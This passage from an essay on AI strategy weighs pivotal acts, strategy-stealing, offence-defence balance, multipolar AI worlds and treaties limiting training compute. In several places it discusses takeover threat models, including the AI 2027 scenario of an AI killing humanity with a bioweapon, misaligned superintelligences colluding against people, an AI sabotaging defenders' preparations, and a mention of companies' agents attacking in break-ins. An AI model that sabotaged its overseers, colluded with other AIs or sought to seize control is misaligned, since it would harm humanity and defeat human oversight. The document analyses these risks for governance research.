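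Critch replies that Wentworth is judging the act without considering the years of fear and distrust that would lead up to it. Neither gives a calculation, so the "orders of magnitude" are a judgement about governments. The comparison with virus research is useful but doesn't settle the question, because a single laboratory has no record of stopping a global technology either.

Yudkowsky raises a different objection to the immune system, asking who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He thinks Critch's proposal sounds less frightening than burning all GPUs only because it is vaguer. This seems right for this example. A shared process involves more people in the decisions, but a system that can disable any computer on Earth is just as coercive for a country that never agreed to it.

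Critics make a similar objection to the single act. One commenter asked what the successful laboratory would do after destroying the chips, since every government would regard it as an enemy and factories would start making new chips. The laboratory would have to defeat the world's armies and then either govern or persuade governments to obey. Wentworth agreed that melting the chips would not be enough alone. If the effect has to last, the limited task starts to look like permanent rule, and an AI that can support permanent rule is hardly easier to build safely than the Friendly AI it was meant to replace.

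Another critic, commenting on *Pivotal acts means something specific*, thinks the term "pivotal act" leads people to look for heroic deeds, which rarely make complex systems safer. That may be true in aviation or medicine, where people can learn from each accident, but it is less convincing for a danger that Yudkowsky thinks will allow only one attempt.

### Who controls the limited system?

If a small group has an obedient AGI that can stop every other AI project, the danger from careless rivals is over, but everyone else depends on that group's character. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, lists this risk separately from extinction in *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* and describes AI-enabled dictatorships as particularly repressive and long-lived.

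The writer Wei Dai raised this problem when he compared several "success stories" for AI safety. In the sovereign singleton story, an AI runs the world on its own judgement. In the pivotal tool story, people use what is roughly a task AGI to carry out a pivotal act. In the corrigible contender story, a semi-autonomous AI serves its users' short-term wishes while competing with other AIs. Among other things, Dai compared how much each story relies on "human safety", meaning how well people's own values and judgement hold up.

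The sovereign relies on this least, because people matter mainly while building it. The pivotal tool relies on it heavily, because people direct it at every step. He rated the contender's reliance as high too, though a reader thought medium would be fairer. Contrary to the usual view of restriction, this comparison implies that the outcome depends more on an AI's users when the AI is more strictly limited to obeying them.

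Wei Dai worries about well-meaning people as well as malicious ones. An AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. Even while sincerely trying to help, it could offer them temptations they can't resist or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. One reply was that a competent, safety-conscious team would use the AI once, to prevent these problems. That makes misuse less likely, but it still relies just as much on the team's good judgement.

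Goertzel answered the worry that his Nanny might make itself a dictator by arguing that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology, and that an AI built to keep its goals has no reason to become greedy. That may be so, but the argument doesn't apply to the people who build it. In one of his two routes, a single party installs the Nanny without permission, and the party most willing to do that may not be the one the rest of the world would choose. This risk is greater if AI improves very quickly. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* notes that rapid, software-driven progress makes it more likely that one laboratory or government will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

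A developer could reduce the danger by building in restrictions on the users as well as the AI. It could require several independent bodies to approve each task, fix the list of permitted tasks in advance, or have the system's authority expire on a set date. Goertzel's Nanny has two such restrictions, a 200-year deadline and a rule against actions most people would oppose.

The drawback of these measures depends on who enforces them. If people do, a determined ruler can replace those people. If the AI does, it has to refuse some orders from its own operators and judge for itself what most people would oppose. It is then no longer a simple tool, and a mistake in that judgement would be hard to correct.

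## Could many restricted systems defend against an unrestricted one?

Nobody would need that much power if the work of stopping dangerous systems didn't fall to a single AI. Suppose many companies and governments run restricted AIs, which together hold most of the world's computers, money and factories. A reckless developer's unrestricted AI would then be one power among many. The restricted systems wouldn't need to carry out a pivotal act, or even know where the dangerous AI was, as long as they could keep it from gaining much more power.

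### The strategy-stealing assumption

The best-known argument that many restricted systems could defend against an unrestricted one uses an idea from the mathematics of games. In Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides, an extra piece never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and then follow the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy. The proof shows that the second player has no advantage, but not how the first player should play.

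Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies the idea to AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to capture a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence that people can decide later how to use.

If an unaligned AI holds 10% of the world's resources, the people who hold the other 90% can be divided into nine groups with 10% each. Each group can do as well as the AI, so each should end up with about a tenth of the influence. Together, people should keep about 90% of the influence without having to defeat the AI.

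The writer Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, complained that "stealing" makes some people think of literal theft. He also thought "assumption" was misleading, because in practice people treat the idea as a goal and work to make it true. If that proves too hard, he added, they should instead try something such as getting far enough ahead to prevent unaligned AIs or persuading governments to coordinate.

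### How the symmetry can fail

The argument requires aligned AI that is as capable as the unaligned kind. Without it, the nine groups have as many computers as their opponent but are worse at planning.

People may also care less about the distant future than an AI does. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage for the AI. For example, suppose people hold 90 units of resources and the AI holds 10. If people spend half of theirs on living well now and the AI invests everything, the human share of invested resources is 82% (45 units against 10) instead of 90%. After that the contest continues as before. Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could be very large, because people might later wish they had cared more about the long term.

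Christiano is particularly worried that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. This is worse than dropping out of the competition, since the AI gains what they give up.

A more basic problem is that the argument treats influence as a fixed total, so whatever one side loses, the other gains. But a war or an engineered plague can leave everyone worse off, and a player who minds this is at a disadvantage. For example, two equally strong players might each have a weapon that wins 60% of the time and destroys both players the other 40%. The careful player values its own victory at 1, the other's victory at ⅔ and destruction at 0. The reckless player values its own victory at 1 and everything else at 0. The careful player decides first whether to use its weapon, and if neither player does, each has an even chance of winning.

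The reckless player will use the weapon if it gets the chance, because 0.6 is better than 0.5. Waiting is therefore worth only 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.4 to the careful player, while using the weapon is worth 0.6 and surrendering is worth about 0.67. So the careful player surrenders because it cares what happens to the world, even though it has the same weapon and the first move.

Restricted systems also couldn't counter every threat by copying it. They could copy a pathogen, but they couldn't use it to deter an AI that doesn't have a body. A surprise attack is hard to copy because the defenders would have to know about the attacker and strike first.

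### What a restriction rules out

Restrictions deliberately make the defending systems less capable than the unrestricted one. A boxed AI can't trade or negotiate at machine speed. An AI with a poor grasp of human psychology can't run a persuasion campaign, and may not recognise one. A system that waits for human approval can't match the speed of one that acts within seconds.

Restrictions matter only where the forbidden strategy is better than every permitted one. A bank's security system, for example, can protect customers from fraudulent emails without sending any. But if the quickest way to gain power is to deceive people, seize computers or copy oneself without permission, a restricted system can't use the best strategy, however many resources it starts with.

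Wei Dai argued that the problem is more general, because an AI that respects its user's short-term wishes will also respect the user's mistakes. One common mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An unaligned AI is not limited in this way and can exploit other people's errors.

Christiano replied that by a short-term wish he meant something like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", rather than "start a car company". An AI with that instruction could use everything it knew about which resources would prove valuable. Wei Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writings described much narrower wishes, such as fixing a bug or arranging an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano was using the narrow meaning to argue that the AI was safe and the broad one to argue that it could compete. Christiano disagreed. He said he meant the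 preferences people would have on reflection, and that the narrow examples were only a training step towards a more capable system.

A careful developer who tells an AI to acquire flexible influence gives up much of the restriction, because that goal is open-ended, while a task AGI is supposed to do a limited job and stop. Restrictions limit a system less as it comes closer to being able to copy any strategy.

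### How long a majority lasts

A performance penalty that looks small in one year can add up over many. As an illustration, suppose restricted systems hold 90% of the world's resources and grow at 20% a year, while an unrestricted system holds 10% and grows at 40%. The restricted side starts with nine times as much, and the ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.4/1.2 each year. The two sides are level after

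ln 9 / ln(1.4/1.2) = 14.3 years.

If the unrestricted system doubles every year, the two sides are level after 4.3 years. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, with the restricted side always growing at 20% a year. None of these growth rates is a forecast.

| Growth of the unrestricted system | Years until level, from 90% | Years until level, from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never | Never |
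| 25% | 54 | 113 |
| 40% | 14 | 30 |
| 100% | 4 | 9 |

Starting with 99% instead of 90% only about doubles the time the restricted majority stays ahead. Reducing the difference in growth rates can extend that time far more. If the majority refused to trade with the unrestricted system, and this cut that system's growth from 40% to 25%, the majority would stay ahead for 54 years instead of 14.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the ratio between two powers stays constant if both grow exponentially at the same rate, but faster-than-exponential growth widens a lead. That could favour the restricted majority, provided they pool what they learn, because nine separate groups with 10 units each have no head start over a rival that also has 10.

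The unrestricted system could defeat the defenders before or after its resources match theirs, depending on how easy it is to attack. In the first example, it is strong enough after about five years if it needs only a quarter of the defenders' resources, and after 21 years if it needs three times as much as they have.

### Software and biology

The offence–defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. It varies between fields and with how much each side invests.

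*The polarity problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, summarises earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe on software. Suppose an attacker and a defender each have enough resources to find one flaw in a large program. They will probably find different flaws, so the defender repairs one and the attacker uses the other. If both invest enough to find nearly all the flaws, the defender has a much better chance of stopping the attack.

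A simple model shows how much "nearly all" matters. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same chance of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. The attack succeeds if the attacker finds a flaw the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 63% |
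| 99.9% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 1% |

Better AI on both sides therefore makes attacks easier at first and harder later. A defender with better tools than the attacker gets past the dangerous stage sooner, but not immediately. If the attacker finds half of the flaws, the attack still succeeds 39% of the time when the defender finds 99% of them, and 5% of the time when the defender finds 99.9%.

Assuming that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is too pessimistic when both use the same AI, because they will tend to find the same ones. A defender who gets the model first can look for the flaws a future attacker would find and repair them. This is the best reason to give defenders early access to a strong cyber model.

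Biological defences are harder to distribute than software fixes. A software company can update a billion machines overnight, but vaccines have to be made and injected, and air filters have to be installed in buildings. An attacker needs only one pathogen that spreads, but defenders don't have to stop every infection. An outbreak dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average, so several imperfect measures can together be enough to end it.

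### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin wants to shift the balance in every field towards defence, an aim he first set out in the essay "My techno-optimism" (discussed in Fortune, 2023). In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he says the abbreviation stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He argues that developers should speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and choose ones that don't put a central authority in charge.

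He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has caught earlier outbreaks, pocket devices detect the new virus in a person's breath, and hospitals can make a vaccine from published instructions within weeks. Buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear a mask when their device detects the virus nearby and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak.

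An example with invented numbers shows why the combination works. Each case would normally cause three more. If 60% of people stop passing the virus on, each case still causes 1.2 and the outbreak grows. If filtered air has also halved transmission, each case causes 0.6 and the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure requires anyone to identify the attacker or decide who may own a laboratory.

Buterin objects to relying on a central protector because the protector may itself be dangerous, and he thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI disaster. He also thinks that refusing to advance is unstable in a free world, since whoever cheats most gets ahead. A careful developer doesn't need any agreement to follow his approach, since it can use its restricted AI to find software flaws or design better air sensors.

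Market incentives may not be enough to get people to install these defences. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. A power company would then have a financial reason to secure its systems before an attack. According to 80,000 Hours, the technology incubator Entrepreneur First started a programme for companies working on defensive acceleration.

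The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that there may not be enough time to build defences. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people may have to slow dangerous work as well as speed up defence. He accepts this and would support further restrictions on AI hardware if liability rules proved too weak.

### Early access in 2026

Developers have tried something like this with cyber models. OpenAI, for example, gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

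The value of early access depends on how soon attackers get a similar model. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability when the AI Security Institute tested them, so the head start is useful but short.

Suppose defenders have four months before attackers catch up, and an organisation installs updates every six months. If the repair for a software flaw is ready on the first day, the organisation has a 67% chance of installing it in time. If testers need two months to find and repair the flaw, the chance drops to 33%. Organisations that update slowly may need faster installation more than better AI.

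The lag is a rough measure of how long a head start lasts, but not of how well the defenders used it. Measuring that would require counting the serious flaws that testers repaired before open models could find them, and the organisations that installed the repairs. A separate risk is that the AIs defenders rely on may themselves attack, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents did in that year's break-ins.

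### Karnofsky's deployment problem

Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI a decade earlier, discusses how a careful developer should use a powerful system once it has one, which he calls the deployment problem (*Racing through a minefield*, 2022). A developer that moves too fast may set off a disaster, but one that moves too slowly may let somebody less careful do so. Karnofsky hopes that at any given time, cautious developers and governments together have enough power to contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous AI or by preventing that AI from causing a catastrophe.

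Karnofsky thinks that if the cautious side gives up AI development entirely, it will probably end up with weaker systems than the incautious side, which makes containment harder. He would rather it build limited AIs first and use them for safety research, with some AIs checking the work of others. He thinks it should share safety methods widely, share evidence of danger selectively, and keep its models' weights secret. Governments could also monitor large projects.

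Karnofsky wants developers to deploy a system urgently once it is safe enough. If safe AIs are already repairing security holes everywhere, a dangerous AI of similar power has fewer to exploit. It would also find it harder to make money or win allies, because it would be competing with safe systems offering the same services.

In principle, the developer should deploy when the risk of waiting exceeds the risk of deploying. For example, suppose a rival's AI will cause a disaster with probability 60% if nobody prepares, and 30% if restricted systems are in wide use. Deploying them is worthwhile if

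(1 − *x*) × 0.7 > 0.4,

where *x* is the chance that the restricted systems themselves cause a disaster. This holds for any *x* below 43%. If they reduce the danger from the rival only to 55%, *x* has to be below 11%. A developer therefore needs to know how much protection its system provides, as well as how safe it is.

Karnofsky warns that developers will be biased towards thinking their own systems are safer than everyone else's. He isn't confident of success even if safe AI takes only about 10% more effort than dangerous AI, because so many developers could skip the extra work. His hopes also depend on companies doing things that markets don't reward. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he now works at Anthropic, which faces the deployment problem itself.

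### Do the defenders have time?

The dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is about how quickly an attack could succeed. In one ending, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering land with factories and solar panels, then kills humanity with a biological weapon. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argues that the scenario gives only one side the benefits of superhuman technology. He reasons that if an AI can build factories across the prairies by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to put sensors and air filters in people's homes.

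In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that defenders could block any particular method of attack if a friendly AI of comparable ability helped them. But he thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome, because the stronger AI could find a method the defenders hadn't considered, or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects making an AI safe would delay a company by more than that.

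Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that a takeover also requires physical equipment, which takes years to build, so a defender six months behind might still be in time. The two mainly disagree about how long an attack would take. A six-month lead is decisive if an attack takes weeks but fairly unimportant if it takes years.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put this into a formula. The leading AI's attack succeeds if

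attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the defender is behind. If the defender is four months behind and needs two months to prepare, any attack that takes less than six months succeeds. The formula favours attackers because the defender has to make up the lag before it can start to prepare. In one of the paper's examples, the lag is months and both attack and defence take days, and the chance that one AI disables the other is at least 92%. If the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack 30 and a defence 3, the chance falls to 0.3%.

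When the *defender* is ahead, the lag delays the attacker instead, so the attack succeeds only if lag plus attack time is less than defence time. With a four-month lead and an attack that takes one month, the defender has five months to prepare. If the defender were four months behind, the same attack would succeed however quickly the defender prepared. This is a strong reason for careful developers not to fall behind, even if they never intend to attack anyone.

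The simple model assumes that the leading AI attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that adding more AIs, each unsure whether it is in the lead, gives all of them more reason to defend. An attacker would have to defeat every opponent, and one of them might already be ahead of it.

Defence in this model means that another AI survives, whether or not people do. An AI in a hardened data centre could survive a plague without losing anything it cared about.

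### One power or many?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligent AIs would be safer than one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If a single AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them are aligned and can argue, trade or form alliances on humanity's behalf. Small states sometimes get their way in international politics in the same ways.

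Whether that is better depends on how many aligned AIs are needed to keep people safe. The following table compares different minimum numbers for a group of ten AIs, assuming each one's alignment is independent of the others'.

| What safety requires | 10% chance each | 50% chance each | 90% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single ruling AI is aligned | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| At least one of ten is aligned | 65% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
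| At least seven of ten are aligned | Under 0.01% | 17% | 99% |
| All ten are aligned | Almost 0% | 0.1% | 35% |

Having many AIs is far safer than having one if a single friendly AI can protect everybody, but far worse if a single dangerous AI can destroy everybody. In the intermediate case, where protection requires a large friendly majority, several powers are safer than one only if most AIs are aligned anyway. Careful developers therefore need a view on the offence–defence balance before they decide how many powers they want.

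The numbers also hold only if the AIs' faults are independent. Abram Demski, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, pointed out that even hundreds of leading companies would probably train their AIs with similar methods and data. If a common method has a hidden fault, all ten AIs may have it. He also noted that in *AI 2027* the best AIs belong to one coalition, so the people who want defensive technology would have to ask the attackers for it, and the attackers could supply poor versions.

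Davidson suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the AI missed a good idea, the company would have some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omission meant, since a bad AI and a reasonable one with different priorities could produce much the same list.

Several dangerous AIs might also cooperate against people. In the same thread, Lukas Finnveden thought misaligned superintelligences would probably join forces to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Another commenter suggested that one of them might prefer a deal with humanity, which could offer it more than the other AIs would. Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't enforce such a deal or check that it was genuine. Restricted AIs could conceivably check it, if they were capable enough to understand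 the misaligned AI's plans.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a world of many AIs could be dangerous even if a good number are friendly, because long wars between them might kill bystanders. If such wars are likely enough, it could be safer to have one ruling AI and accept the single risk that it is unfriendly.

Kokotajlo doesn't want a single AI in charge and would prefer that countries coordinate on AGI development. He thinks this could work even though he expects attack to be easier than defence. He argues that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone perfect body armour. Kokotajlo thinks disaster could perhaps be avoided if less powerful AIs were misaligned, but not if the most powerful ones were.

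Treating restricted systems as separate powers may also be wrong. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. In the paper's example, four agents together do a job that none could do alone: one plans a financial report, another searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them.

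Drexler's services could combine in the same way. A group of restricted defenders might therefore become more capable than any of their developers intended, which would help against an unrestricted rival but could also create a new one. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a patchwork AGI might go unrecognised for some time, because developers test their agents one by one. They suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems no single member could solve, and for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

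Their four layers of safeguards cover the rules of the market where agents trade, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The layers protect well only if they don't all fail for the same reasons. In the most cautious version, agents work in a closed environment, receive outside data through approved channels, and need a person's approval before their code or payments affect the real world. These limits would make it harder for restricted agents to turn into something dangerous, but would also slow their response to an attack by an AI that doesn't need approval.

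## Can limits be imposed on every developer?

Approval steps put the defenders at a disadvantage only because the attacker skips them. If every developer had to wait for the same approval, nobody would fall behind by waiting. Collective restraint means holding several developers or states to the same limits by agreement, law or threat, and it is the most direct way to turn a local solution into a global one. The limits still reduce the careful developer's performance, but they also reduce its rivals' performance, so it can keep whatever lead it had.

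Someone has to get reckless developers to accept the limits, by agreement or by force, and check whether they comply. Carlsmith describes a spectrum from one country imposing limits on the rest of the world to every country joining voluntarily. Coercion requires less consent but carries a greater risk of war.

### Four routes

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four scenarios. In the one they favour, countries build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work, and later use it to halt frontier development everywhere. In a US national project, the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control development elsewhere. Under light regulation, private companies carry on much as they do now. Under threat of sabotage, states hold each other back by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead.

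The ratings in the last column are theirs, and "lock-in" means a harmful and lasting state of affairs such as a global dictatorship.

| Route | Who must agree | What needs watching | Likely failure | Rated risk: loss of control / war / lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | The US and China, then nearly every state | Chips, data centres and research | A secret project, or a member that leaves | Low / low / medium |
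| US national project | The US government | Rivals' progress and the size of the US lead | An unsafe AI, a lost lead or a war | High / high / high |
| Light regulation | Each government, for its own companies | Whatever home law requires | Companies keep racing, at home and abroad | High / medium / medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Nobody | Rivals' projects, mostly by spying | Hidden or hardened projects, or escalation | Medium / high / medium |

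These judgements come from two researchers at MIRI, which favours a halt, and they assume that the halt is successfully built. Even so, the researchers rate the risk of lock-in under a halt no lower than under light regulation. They rate the risk of misuse as high only under light regulation, because they expect companies to release very capable open models that terrorists could use.

### Licensing at home

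A government could go much further than light regulation by licensing AI development. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this, since states already have the means to make companies obey. Before each potentially dangerous step, a company would give a regulator a safety case, a detailed argument that the next system will be safe. It would be illegal to go ahead until a neutral third party had certified the safety case. Companies could still compete and keep their secrets from each other. The regulator would not own any AI, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them.

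This would help a careful developer whose riskier rivals are all in the same country. It would also cover the closest races of 2026, which were between leading American laboratories only weeks or months apart. But a licence doesn't bind a foreign state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

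Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies slows Chinese ones too (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with him). He also suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development.

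If he is right, a Chinese company would catch up with a paused American leader and then slow down, because it would have nobody left to copy. The United States would lose its lead, but the world would still gain time, which is a much better result than in a simple race. This depends on Chinese laboratories being unable to advance the frontier themselves, which nobody has tested.

### Limits imposed by the leader

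A coalition in the lead could try to impose limits without its rivals' consent. Dario Amodei outlined such a strategy in a 2024 essay, which Carlsmith quotes. A group of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use military superiority to pressure other countries and offer a share of AI's benefits to those that supported it. Amodei hoped that non-democracies would eventually join willingly. Carlsmith notes that the same coalition could enforce safety limits, though Amodei's essay wasn't mainly about safety.

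Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a similar deal, to be offered later. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In exchange, China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

A coalition that dictates the limits doesn't have to let its rivals judge the safety of its own systems, so it can keep its methods secret. But it has to race before it can restrain other developers, so a careful developer would have to loosen its own limits now in the hope of imposing limits on others later.

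Barnett and Scher list seven things a US national project would have to get right, including keeping its lead, avoiding war, building AI that stays under control, and preventing its own leaders from seizing power. To illustrate with invented odds, if each had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of getting all seven right would be 21%, so the plan would probably fail even though each step was likely to succeed.

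Trying to build AGI before rivals do could also provoke a race. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The paper warns that if the United States provokes a race, it might lose, the race might lead to war, or both countries might lose control of what they build.

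The physicist Max Tegmark bases his criticism of the coalition strategy on the last of these. He regards the pursuit of AGI as a suicide race rather than an arms race, because a country that can't control its AGI gains nothing by building it first. He wants both countries to develop increasingly powerful tools that their makers can show to be controllable. Neither would have a reason to try to conquer the other, since nuclear deterrence would still work. Like Aguirre, he wants developers to quantify the risk of their systems.

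One reader replied that Amodei may fear permanent authoritarian rule more than loss of control. Another pointed out that such rule is only a danger if AI stays under control, since a dictator can't rule through an AI that nobody controls. Suppose a controlled superintelligence has a 60% chance of leading to lasting authoritarian rule. If developers have a 30% chance of keeping control, the chance of such rule is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, and the chance of losing control is 70%. If their chance of keeping control is 90%, the figures are 54% and 10%. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous a dictator with superintelligence would be but disagree about the coalition, because they disagree about how hard AI is to control.

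Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing the frontier put more weight on restraint.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to restrain each other without a treaty. They call this balance mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project, at first perhaps with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. They think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

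Carlsmith sees the appeal of a system that grows out of existing rivalries and needs no central authority. But he finds it dangerously unstable, partly because it fails if countries learn to defend their projects.

An invented example shows how much defences matter. Suppose a state gains 10 if its project succeeds and loses 5 if a rival wrecks it. It holds back only if the chance of being stopped is above two-thirds. A rival that detects 90% of such projects and can wreck 80% of those it detects will stop 72% of them, which is just enough to deter the state. If the state moves its computers to a hardened underground site and the rival's success rate drops to 50%, the rival stops only 45%, and the project becomes worth attempting.

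Detection may be the weaker part. Spies can find a project that uses many thousands of chips, but Barnett and Scher warn that future projects may need fewer. They also point out that security would have to be good enough to stop terrorists from stealing an AI, yet poor enough to let foreign governments see the AI's progress and sabotage it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could disagree about who is ahead.

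That uncertainty makes escalation more likely. The victim of a strike may be a nuclear power, and a government that fears losing its deterrent, even mistakenly, could be quick to act in a crisis.

Sabotage also gives developers little incentive to be careful. Rivals fear being dominated, and a well-controlled American AGI might frighten China as much as a badly controlled one. Rivals could therefore sabotage a careful developer because it can control its system.

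Threats may be more useful for backing up an agreement. If a member expels the inspectors, the others need some way to stop that member. Carlsmith suggests that members could build approved data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that each member has something to lose by cheating.

### Why inspectors can count chips but not ideas

Agreements to limit AI need something that inspectors can find, which is mainly chips. These are expensive, specialised and made by very few companies. The most important companies in the supply chain are TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and ASML, the Dutch company that supplies TSMC's most advanced machines. Frontier developers need thousands of chips, housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

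Scher and colleagues therefore set their limits by the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

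If each chip carries out 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for needing approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for the outright ban. Fifty such clusters could reach the ban threshold in about two weeks if the connections between them were fast enough. This is why Scher and colleagues want to track down existing chips as well as new ones.

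Inspectors also have to find out what the chips are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, they would install simple verification devices in every data centre and build a separate data centre that both sides trust. Its computers could check the records without revealing private information to either side. According to the report, some other AI activities would probably be harder to verify.

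Better training methods undermine limits on chips. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five years will achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The 16-chip limit would have to fall to one chip in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

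Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing power by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A jump of that size could make a limit obsolete before anyone had time to renegotiate it.

Research teams leave far less evidence for inspectors to find than data centres do. The United States might know where China's large data centres are and still not know whether a secret team is testing new methods on uncounted chips. Carlsmith compares this with the treaty against biological weapons, which had no effective means of verification. The Soviet Union violated it for many years with a huge weapons programme.

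He also worries that the race would continue in secret. Even if all governments wanted algorithmic research to stop, each might carry on because it expected the others to. But cheating is harder because experiments on new methods use a lot of computing power and because, Scher and colleagues think, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could rely on controlling chips for at least a few years, and possibly much longer, but that algorithmic progress might make a pause lasting decades fail.

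### A treaty to halt large training runs

Draft treaties on AI limits date back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI, borrowing principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues explain in much more detail how inspectors would enforce such a moratorium.

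The United States and China would lead the agreement and sit on its executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. Each could also collect its own evidence, because neither would trust the other. Police and intelligence agencies would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips, since no remote method is reliable enough.

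The proposed limit on training compute is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and companies could develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars. But governments would ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify. To enforce the ban, they would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would check whether permitted training runs used unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done banned research.

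Countries that refused to join the treaty would face export controls and economic sanctions. If one of them still tried to build superintelligence, members could escalate to other means of disrupting the project, including sabotage. The treaty would therefore bind even states that hadn't consented to it.

Scher and colleagues want to stop before AGI can automate AI research. If a dangerous system already existed, inspectors would have to control how people used it as well as controlling new training runs. There may not be much time to stop, since Kokotajlo's median estimate, in his July interview, was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

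Another weakness is that existing chips would remain in use, so a country that abandoned the treaty could quickly start a large training run. If members dismantled the chips and the chip factories instead, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give the others time to intervene. But people would lose much of the benefit of today's AI. Scher and colleagues chose to allow existing chips because they thought it politically more realistic, and they acknowledge they may have struck the wrong balance.

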